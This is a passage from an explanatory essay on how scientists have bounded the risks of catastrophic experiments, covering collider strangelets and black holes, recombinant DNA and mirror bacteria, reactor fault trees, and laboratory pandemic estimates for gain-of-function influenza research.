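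He argued more generally that observation alone cannot establish such a bound. To claim that a risk is below 10^-8, one must be comparably confident in every assumption linking the natural collisions to the artificial ones. Neither review included an estimate of that confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later gave a formula for this kind of doubt.

### "Safe for 500 million years"

Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The number is 1 divided by the yearly risk bound of 2 × 10^-9. If the risk were that high every year, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, and the chance of destroying the Earth during it would be about 63%. Kent pointed out that the bound makes destruction unlikely only in the early part of such a run.

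Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of their review. They said that two of their lunar bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", although the weaker one was then about 1 in 10,000. Kent suggested an explanation in a note he added in 2015. Under the weakest lunar bound, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving them all would be e^-10,000, or effectively zero, so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore firmly rules out near-certain destruction but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

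Bounds at the usual 95% confidence, calculated with the 3/N rule, would be about three times weaker than the published figures.

Kent also compared the bounds with existing safety policy. British rules for radioactive waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an event that might kill about five people. Scaling that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives a maximum yearly risk of about 10^-15 for an event that would kill six billion people, which is two million times lower than the supernova bound. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a more lenient test, which would accept an artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 10^-9 a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself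 by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues revised their review. They removed the reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also accepted that the supernova argument might not rule out strangelets with certain lifetimes. They conceded that, under the worst assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They still thought RHIC was safe, because they found the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets compelling even without the bounds.

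That position is defensible, but it differs from the assurance the public had heard. According to Kent, the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

### The LHC and dense stars

The supernova bound was much weaker for the LHC, because cosmic rays that match its collisions between lead nuclei are rarer. Dar and colleagues estimated that the LHC's safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's and suggested improving the argument. Their figures imply only that the risk from ten years of such collisions is below about 1 in 1,000.

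By 2008 physicists had results from RHIC itself. Ellis and colleagues reported that the particles it produced fitted a simple model in which output depends on the collision's temperature and nucleon density. The model predicted a similar temperature and a lower density at the LHC, so if strangelets exist at all, the LHC should produce fewer of them than RHIC. This argument depends on the model holding at the higher energy, but not on slow collisions in space.

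Black holes had meanwhile become a more serious question, because theorists had concluded in 2001 that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, which could make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Johnson describes how a 2003 CERN safety report relied on Hawking radiation, a quantum process that should make black holes lose energy and would make such tiny ones vanish almost at once. Nobody had observed this process, however, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how later writings by the physicist William Unruh weakened the report's argument.

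In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation does not occur. They first considered black holes with an electric charge, which most would have at first because they would form from charged quarks. Electrical forces would stop even a fast charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun. If the LHC could make charged, stable black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them in both, with no visible effect.

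The remaining case is a black hole that is both stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano thought this combination physically odd, because the process that removes a black hole's charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. But the Earth's long survival doesn't show that such black holes are harmless, because one made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC could stay. Giddings and Mangano calculated that most of those made at the LHC would also be fast enough to escape.

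Physicists turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf has roughly the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. Such stars could stop a fast neutral black hole that would pass through the Earth. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have consumed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old.

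The conclusion depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is above about 15 ångströms, dense stars would not have lasted as long as they have. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

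Giddings and Mangano took the pessimistic value at each uncertain step. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a dense star. They also assumed that the highest-energy cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence for protons. A heavy nucleus shares its energy among many nucleons, so this assumption reduces the number of black holes cosmic rays could have made. They also allowed for the strong magnetic fields of dense stars, which can keep cosmic rays from reaching the surface at full energy.

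The safety argument now depended on the ages of the stars, the number of suitable cosmic rays that hit them and the calculation of how a neutral black hole slows down. These conditions concern fairly well-understood matter and hold whatever happens inside the black hole, so the argument is considerably stronger than the lunar one, though it still assumes that general physical laws hold.

It did not satisfy every critic. Rainer Plaga published a further argument about black holes that decay slowly, and Johnson notes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all. CERN's scientists never formally answered another critic, Otto Rössler, according to *The Black Hole Case*. An objection may go unanswered because it is weak, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the reason.

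Critics also objected to the choice of reviewers. CERN had presented its 2003 panel as independent but made no such claim for the 2008 group, whose members were physicists with ties to its own theory division. One member, John Ellis, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". This criticism does not refute the calculations, which anyone with the training can check. Kapusta reports an earlier proposal by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero for two teams, one to assess an experiment objectively and the other to try to prove it dangerous.

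Experts also have to repeat the comparison with nature whenever collider energy rises. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, recalculated the production, trapping and growth of stable black holes for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They again used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, and added natural sources of black holes that earlier work had not considered.

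### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Hut and Rees treated our existence as evidence that no vacuum decay had taken place in our past light cone. That inference is certainly correct, but our existence is weak evidence of how often vacuum decay occurs. Suppose vacuum decay destroys most regions of the universe within a few thousand years of their becoming habitable. Any observers would live in one of the rare regions it had missed, and they would find no such event in their history, just as observers in a perfectly safe universe would. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

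One could reply that a safe universe would contain far more observers, so our existence is evidence that the universe is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate.

The effect also weakens the lunar evidence. Dar and colleagues expected a runaway strangelet to release several MeV for each nucleon it converted. If the Moon had been converted, it would have released as much energy as the Sun does in a few thousand years, from only 384,000 kilometres away, and nobody on Earth would have survived to observe it. Evidence from distant stars avoids this problem because astronomers could see a white dwarf disappear, or more supernovae than expected in another galaxy, and live to report it.

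Distant objects can't provide such evidence about vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and destroy us as soon as we could see it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom got around this problem in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005) by using the date when the Earth formed.

If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because few regions would survive long enough to produce observers later. At a rate of one catastrophe per billion years, a region has less than a 1% chance of lasting an extra five billion years. For every civilisation on a planet that formed as late as ours, there would be about 150 on similar planets that formed five billion years earlier, if both kinds of planet had formed in equal numbers. Yet the Earth formed about 4.6 billion years ago, when the universe was already some nine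 billion years old. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this fact with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

The reasoning depends on the Earth being a typical inhabited planet and on the estimated formation dates being roughly right. It works best for a danger that was present before the planet existed. If the danger began only when a planet formed, early and late planets would have the same chance of lasting until observers evolved, so the Earth's formation date would not be evidence of how large the danger is.

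Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays repeat the LHC's entire programme of collisions about 3 × 10^13 times a second across the visible universe, which comes to about 10^30 times in a billion years. If that rate has stayed roughly the same throughout, a limit of one catastrophe per billion years means that the chance of one LHC programme triggering vacuum decay is below about 1 in 10^30.

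## Laboratory tests of the feared outcome in recombinant DNA and mirror life

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides. Biologists knew of no natural record comparable to the collisions in space that physicists used to check their fears about colliders, but they could make some of the organisms they feared in a sealed laboratory and test their effects on animals.

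### The pause and the containment rules

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) traces the controversy to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students was curious whether bacteria would reproduce the virus's DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. The bacteria were *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which live in the human gut, and he feared a disaster if a virus used in such research turned out to cause cancer in people.

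Three years later Berg himself led a public call for scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues worried that *E. coli* might pass the new DNA to other bacteria, including some that cause disease, and so spread it widely. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

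In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause in recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
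|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes | Good practice in an ordinary clinical laboratory |
| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
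| High | Work that might create a severe danger to health or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated waste and rigorously tested weak bacteria |

The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous to do in any existing laboratory, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. On the final morning, only four or five people voted against the statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter that called for the pause.

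The next day, a new committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Time's *Doomsday* described the lowest, P-1, as standard laboratory precautions and the highest, P-4, as an ultrasecure laboratory for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells.

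### Two conditions and how biologists tested them

The case for resuming the work depended on laboratory strains surviving poorly outside the laboratory and on the inserted genes not making those strains dangerous. An escaped bacterium that soon died could still do harm if it first passed its new DNA to a hardier one, so biologists also had to know how often such transfers happened.

Much of the evidence concerned K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that doctors had cultured from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s and that laboratories worldwide later adopted. Fredrickson recounts that at Asilomar two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to transfer its plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other intestinal bacteria. Both men published studies that year in which volunteers swallowed K-12 and it disappeared from their intestines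 within days.

These studies tested K-12 without the kinds of foreign DNA that worried people. The conference organisers admitted that scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived in nature, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help or hinder them. They added that molecular biologists did not usually do such research and would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

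Those specialists considered the second condition at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977. Some researchers had deliberately inserted genes into K-12 that help other bacteria cause disease, but it had still not become a pathogen. A bacterium usually needs many traits to cause disease, such as the ability to attach to tissue and resist the body's defences. K-12 had lost several of these traits during decades in the laboratory, and a single inserted gene would not restore them all. Fredrickson writes that participants at the meeting concluded that the conversion of K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen was not a serious hazard. A working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations two years earlier, but the debate there moved too fast for most participants to absorb them.

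### The polyoma experiments

The Falmouth evidence had little bearing on tumour viruses. A harmless bacterium might still carry viral DNA into an animal's body, where the DNA could enter the animal's cells and start an infection or a cancer. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended Asilomar, later asked how anyone could settle such questions without experimenting and "without taking a minimum of risk".

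Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, took that risk with polyoma, a mouse virus that can also cause tumours in newborn hamsters. They chose it because with it they could detect even a rare failure. A very small dose infects a mouse, which then produces antibodies that a blood test can detect. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus itself or its DNA without bacteria.

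Mice did not become infected when they swallowed or were injected with live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. The virus, its free DNA, and viral DNA that the team had recovered from the recombinant molecule all infected mice. The recovered DNA's ability to infect showed that the bacteria had copied it intact, so damage during cloning could not explain why the bacteria caused no infection.

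Cloning polyoma DNA greatly reduced the danger of infection but did not always remove it. When a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, carried two copies of the viral DNA end to end, the material could infect mice after injection, although far less readily than polyoma itself. A mouse cell can recover a complete viral genome more easily from two copies in a row than from a single inserted copy, which has bacterial or phage DNA attached at both ends.

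A null result of this kind can support a much stronger bound than one based only on the number of animals. Suppose that 60 mice each receive a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. By the 3/N rule, the upper bound on the chance of infection is 5% per mouse. If the bacteria act independently, the bound is 1 in 20 billion per bacterium, which is more useful for assessing a laboratory accident in which a worker swallows a few thousand cells. But the bacteria all carry the same DNA and come from the same strain, so the bound applies only to that combination.

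The containment rules slowed the test meant to show whether they were necessary. The team was cloning DNA from a tumour virus, so it needed a P-4 laboratory. Time described one at the NIH, where "worst case" experiments were to begin, as a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence. NIH virologists had discussed the design in 1976, but the first results appeared only in 1979. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

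Officials used the polyoma results to argue for looser rules, though the NIH had already begun revising the rules because of other evidence. It made its first major revision in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared, and by then infectious-disease specialists largely agreed that K-12 was safe. In 1979 the NIH presented the polyoma findings to the press as reassuring. It relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

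### What one virus in one bacterium could represent

Critics said the test was not a worst case. According to a column in the environmental magazine Grist, the historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which the virologists planned the test. They considered using bacteria that were more likely to thrive in animals. One participant conceded that known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them politically in the wrong direction, and another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". They chose the weakened bacteria, so the test combined a demanding choice of inserted DNA, polyoma, with a host that was less likely to thrive in animals.

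Grist's column goes further and accuses the scientists of fudging the test. It says that the bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The column gives no numbers and does not say how the animals were exposed. The claim about publication is hard to accept as it stands, because Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published their tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979. Tumours would not necessarily contradict the mouse results, since a fragment of polyoma DNA can be enough to start a tumour in a hamster, while infecting a mouse takes the complete virus. But they would show that the lack of infection in mice did not rule out harm.

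The choice of K-12 as the host is easier to defend if the claim is narrow. Most laboratories were using K-12, so a test in a hardier bacterium would have exaggerated the danger of their work. Besides the polyoma tests, specialists had evidence that recombinant bacteria did not compete successfully with their unmodified relatives in the cases they had examined, and there were signs that similar combinations of DNA arose in nature. These points are a good defense of work with K-12. They support the statement that "this form of research is perfectly safe", which Grist attributes to the 1979 press conference, only if "this form" means K-12 and closely related systems.

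The polyoma team had also tested only one kind of harm, that DNA from animals or plants, once put into a bacterium, might enter an animal's or plant's cells. A working group at Asilomar had described this danger and two others: the DNA might make the bacterium produce a toxin, or make it more virulent or able to live in new places. A bacterium with a toxin gene could harm its host without any DNA leaving the bacterium, so healthy mice in the polyoma test were no evidence about toxins.

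Some critics thought no laboratory could test their main concern. In *Dealing With Experts*, the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People questioned whether molecular biologists or anyone else knew enough to guess at the wider ecological and evolutionary threats. An experiment with caged mice cannot show what a bacterium would do over decades in soil or rivers. The objection is fair, but it could apply to almost any new organism and offers no way to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones.

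LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that, with hindsight, one can argue that recombinant DNA research posed no unique dangers. He thinks the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson insisted that nobody should judge the Asilomar decision by the later absence of disasters, because the scientists who made it did not yet have that record.

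### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Existing life cannot evolve into a mirror organism, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium.

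In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Most had initially doubted that such bacteria could pose major risks, and some had hoped to create them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) said they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to build one was probably at least a decade away.

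Their argument has several steps, some better supported than others. A mirror bacterium would first have to find food. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version should too, and such nutrients exist both in the environment and inside possible hosts. This step is fairly secure because mirror-image molecules behave identically when everything around them is also reversed or has no handedness.

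The bacterium would then have to escape the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal normally clears them. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria would instead multiply unchecked. But the experiments used isolated proteins, and a living cell exposes the body to many kinds of molecule at once. Some defences may not depend on handedness, and nobody has measured how well they would work against a whole mirror cell.

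Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, because these viruses depend on the molecular machinery of a cell with normal handedness. Adamala and colleagues thought that mirror bacteria would probably also evade many of the predators that eat bacteria, but they were less sure of this than of the resistance to viruses. They also acknowledged that mirror bacteria would be worse at using nutrients with normal handedness. The least certain part of the argument is the ecological question of whether freedom from viruses would outweigh this disadvantage.

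Testing a living mirror bacterium would provide the most direct evidence, but someone would have to create the hazard first. Some research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them raises the same problem. Rowe and Martin took a smaller risk because polyoma already infected mice, K-12 was already in laboratories everywhere, and the worst result they expected was an infection they knew how to detect.

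Researchers might propose to build only a weakened mirror bacterium that needs a nutrient not found in nature. The Asilomar participants had placed great hope in weakened strains. Adamala and colleagues replied that evolution or human error could make such safeguards fail, and that once a weakened strain existed, someone could fairly easily engineer a version without the safeguards. Others could copy the method used to build it. A test might therefore show that one weakened strain was harmless while making it easier to produce a dangerous one.

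They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support such work. They did not want new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. They thought other methods could provide most of the benefits expected of mirror bacteria.

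Adamala and colleagues made the stricter recommendation because they saw no safe first stage and expected that no treatment or engineered crop could stop mirror bacteria once the bacteria had spread worldwide. Berg and colleagues could resume most work in stages with a familiar bacterium. Both groups were worried about potential risks, and the stricter recommendation does not mean that the evidence of harm was better than in 1974.

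They asked other scientists for contrary arguments and evidence. According to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), several of them were helping to plan 2025 meetings on the findings at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. Two co-authors later restated the warning in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, which gives a range of 10 to 30 years before someone could build such an organism.

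Sceptics can test their case without a mirror bacterium. A global catastrophe requires the bacterium to feed, evade defences and spread, so strong evidence that it could not do any one of these would rule out that scenario. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which could show that some defences still respond. Researchers could also test how fast ordinary bacteria grow in blood or soil when they can use only nutrients without handedness. The case for a global disaster would be much weaker if growth were negligible everywhere, and stronger if growth were rapid, though rapid growth would not prove that mirror bacteria could survive in the wild.

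### From a test organism to a technology

A null result for one organism can apply to others if the same barrier would stop them. For viral DNA in K-12 to infect an animal, it must leave the bacterium, enter one of the animal's cells and separate from the DNA around it. The DNA of most other animal viruses would face the same obstacles in K-12, so the polyoma result is reasonable evidence about them. The inference is weaker for a bacterium that can invade animal cells, because it could carry the DNA past the first two obstacles.

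The barriers that stop ordinary bacteria from spreading may not stop mirror bacteria. E. coli K-12 dies out in the gut partly because other bacteria and the body's defences get rid of it, and reversed molecules might disrupt these interactions. Experiments in which ordinary K-12 proves harmless, however many there are, would therefore be poor evidence about mirror K-12.

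## Models that add up failures in reactors and virus laboratories

Nobody can test a reactor meltdown or a pandemic the way biologists could test recombinant bacteria on mice. But both usually require several failures, some of which happen often enough to count. Engineers estimate how often each failure occurs and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole accident.

### Event trees and fault trees

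An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a pump that does not start, to everything that could have caused it. If an accident requires several failures together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

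Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, and any one of them can cool the core after a pipe bursts. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A fault tree for each pump might show that its own parts fail 9 times in 1,000 demands and its electricity supply fails once in 1,000, which together make 1 in 100. If all three pumps use the same supply, the chance of losing them all becomes

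1/1,000 + (9/1,000)³ ≈ 1/1,000

This is a thousand times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing the pumps one at a time would not reveal it, and adding a fourth pump on the same supply would hardly help.

An assurance based on such a model depends on three conditions. The list of failure paths must be complete, because the total leaves out any path that nobody thought of and so understates the risk. Failures that the model treats as independent must really be independent. The failure rates must come from equipment, people and conditions like those in the plant or laboratory being assessed.

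### From the worst case to a probability

Early reactor studies focused on how bad an accident could be. In 1957, while Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a study called WASH-740. It considered an accident in which a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and also lost its emergency cooling and its containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

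The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the accident's probability. It called the likelihood "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. The AEC could cite these odds when critics cited the deaths, but they did not come from an analysis of which equipment would have to fail.

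Some AEC officials hoped fault trees would settle the matter by letting them compare meltdowns with other disasters. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff led a three-year, $3 million study, published in 1975 as WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report. The team improved fault-tree methods considerably. Its calculations were still uncertain because data were limited, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The team estimated the probability of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

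The study's executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. After heavy criticism, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC, the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones". In September 1978 the group concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. This meant that the error bounds were too narrow, but it did not imply that the true risk was above 1 in 20,000.

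The nuclear industry's researchers defended the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that WASH-1400 was probably too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, the error was less than a factor of four. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) said that the core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation". It compared the prediction with the record of commercial reactors and, in one version, also included US Navy reactors.

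That claim was too strong for the evidence available in 1981. By the 3/N rule, it would take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have still run for less than half that long in total. Naval reactors add to the total, but their designs, crews and duties differ from those of power reactors.

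### Predictions and the accident record

Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. They damaged five reactor cores in total, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Both counts would be higher if they included smaller accidents at early reactors.

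By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect about 0.7 meltdowns in that time. If accidents happen independently at that rate, the chance of three or more is about 4%. The chance of five or more is about 0.1%, but that figure is misleading because the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. An earthquake cut off the site's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, disabling equipment at several reactors, just as the shared electricity supply disables all three pumps in the example.

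Stopping the count just after an accident also exaggerates the rate. By 2026 the total had passed 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of meltdowns over that period was about one, and the chance of three or more accidents was about 8%. The observed rate is roughly 1 accident in 7,000 reactor-years, or 1 melted reactor in 4,000. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the average reactor was more dangerous than WASH-1400's figure implies.

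Defenders of the models reply that WASH-1400 analysed two American plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, rather than the average reactor. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with no comparable containment, and neither American plant faced Fukushima's tsunami hazard. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident, at Three Mile Island. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate.

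This reply is right about Chernobyl but weaker for Fukushima, where two of the melted reactors had much the same General Electric design as Peach Bottom's. The main difference was the site, so applying the American figure in Japan would have required a separate analysis of earthquakes and floods there. The reply defends the model by limiting its assurance to particular plants, which is not enough for a government that wants to know how often a meltdown will happen somewhere in the world.

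Rasmussen later pointed out that his core-melt estimate agreed closely with one in NUREG-1150, a newer NRC study. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with experience, because two teams using similar methods can miss the same failure path.

Three Mile Island nevertheless revived interest in the method. The accident began with a fairly minor fault, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, whereas designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Analysts can use a fault tree to find a plant's weak points even if the overall probability they calculate is badly wrong, although regulators later compared these overall probabilities with numerical safety goals.

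### Two estimates of a laboratory-made pandemic

Biologists used the same kind of reasoning in a dispute over influenza. In 2011 two teams, one of them led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that they had made H5N1 bird influenza spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work, a form of gain-of-function research, would help predict pandemics, but critics feared an infected laboratory worker might start one. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals.

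Two months later, the public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published a rough calculation. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives

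0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They reported a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million figure seems to be a slip, since their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with a lower end of roughly 20 million.

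They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might overstate or understate the risk. Many laboratories use stronger precautions than standard level 3, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 was probably higher.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started with the same American records and concluded that an infection that spreads to other people would happen at his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower. The table breaks down the difference.

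| Change in the calculation | Fouchier's reason | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections | None of the reported infections was viral, so he used "less than one" instead of four | 4 times |
| Count people instead of laboratories | Ten people had access to his laboratory, against an average of about 34 | 3.4 times |
| Allow for better containment | Sealed cabinets, trained staff and work in pairs | 10 times |
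| Allow for vaccination | About 65% effective | 2.9 times |
| Allow for antiviral drugs | About 80% effective when given early | 5 times |
| Assume less virus is shed | Infected workers would be vaccinated and treated | 100 times |
| Allow for quarantine | One contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Assume less spread between people | The viruses were adapted to ferrets | 2 times |

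The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. So most of the gap comes from Fouchier's view of what would happen after a worker was infected, and relatively little comes from the historical record.

### One missed exposure can defeat several safeguards

Some of Fouchier's reductions are well supported. His laboratory kept the viruses in airtight cabinets, whereas ordinary level 3 laboratories use open-fronted ones, so it is reasonable to expect fewer infections. But he acknowledged that nobody had measured the benefit and that he was assuming at least a tenfold reduction. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that number arbitrary.

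They also objected to his use of a record with no viral infections. By the 3/N rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years gives an upper bound of about 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly lower than their original 0.2%. The record covered only the United States, and staff had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories elsewhere, including China, Singapore, Russia and the United Kingdom.

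Fouchier's calculation may also count the benefit of vaccines and drugs twice. The historical rate already includes many workers who had received vaccines or prompt treatment, so he should not have deducted the full benefit again. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that vaccination and treatment together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if both worked against the engineered strain.

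The weakest assumption in Fouchier's calculation is that safeguards fail independently. Early drug treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infected worker in ten goes unnoticed, that worker receives neither, and quarantine cuts the average risk of spread about ninefold instead of 100-fold.

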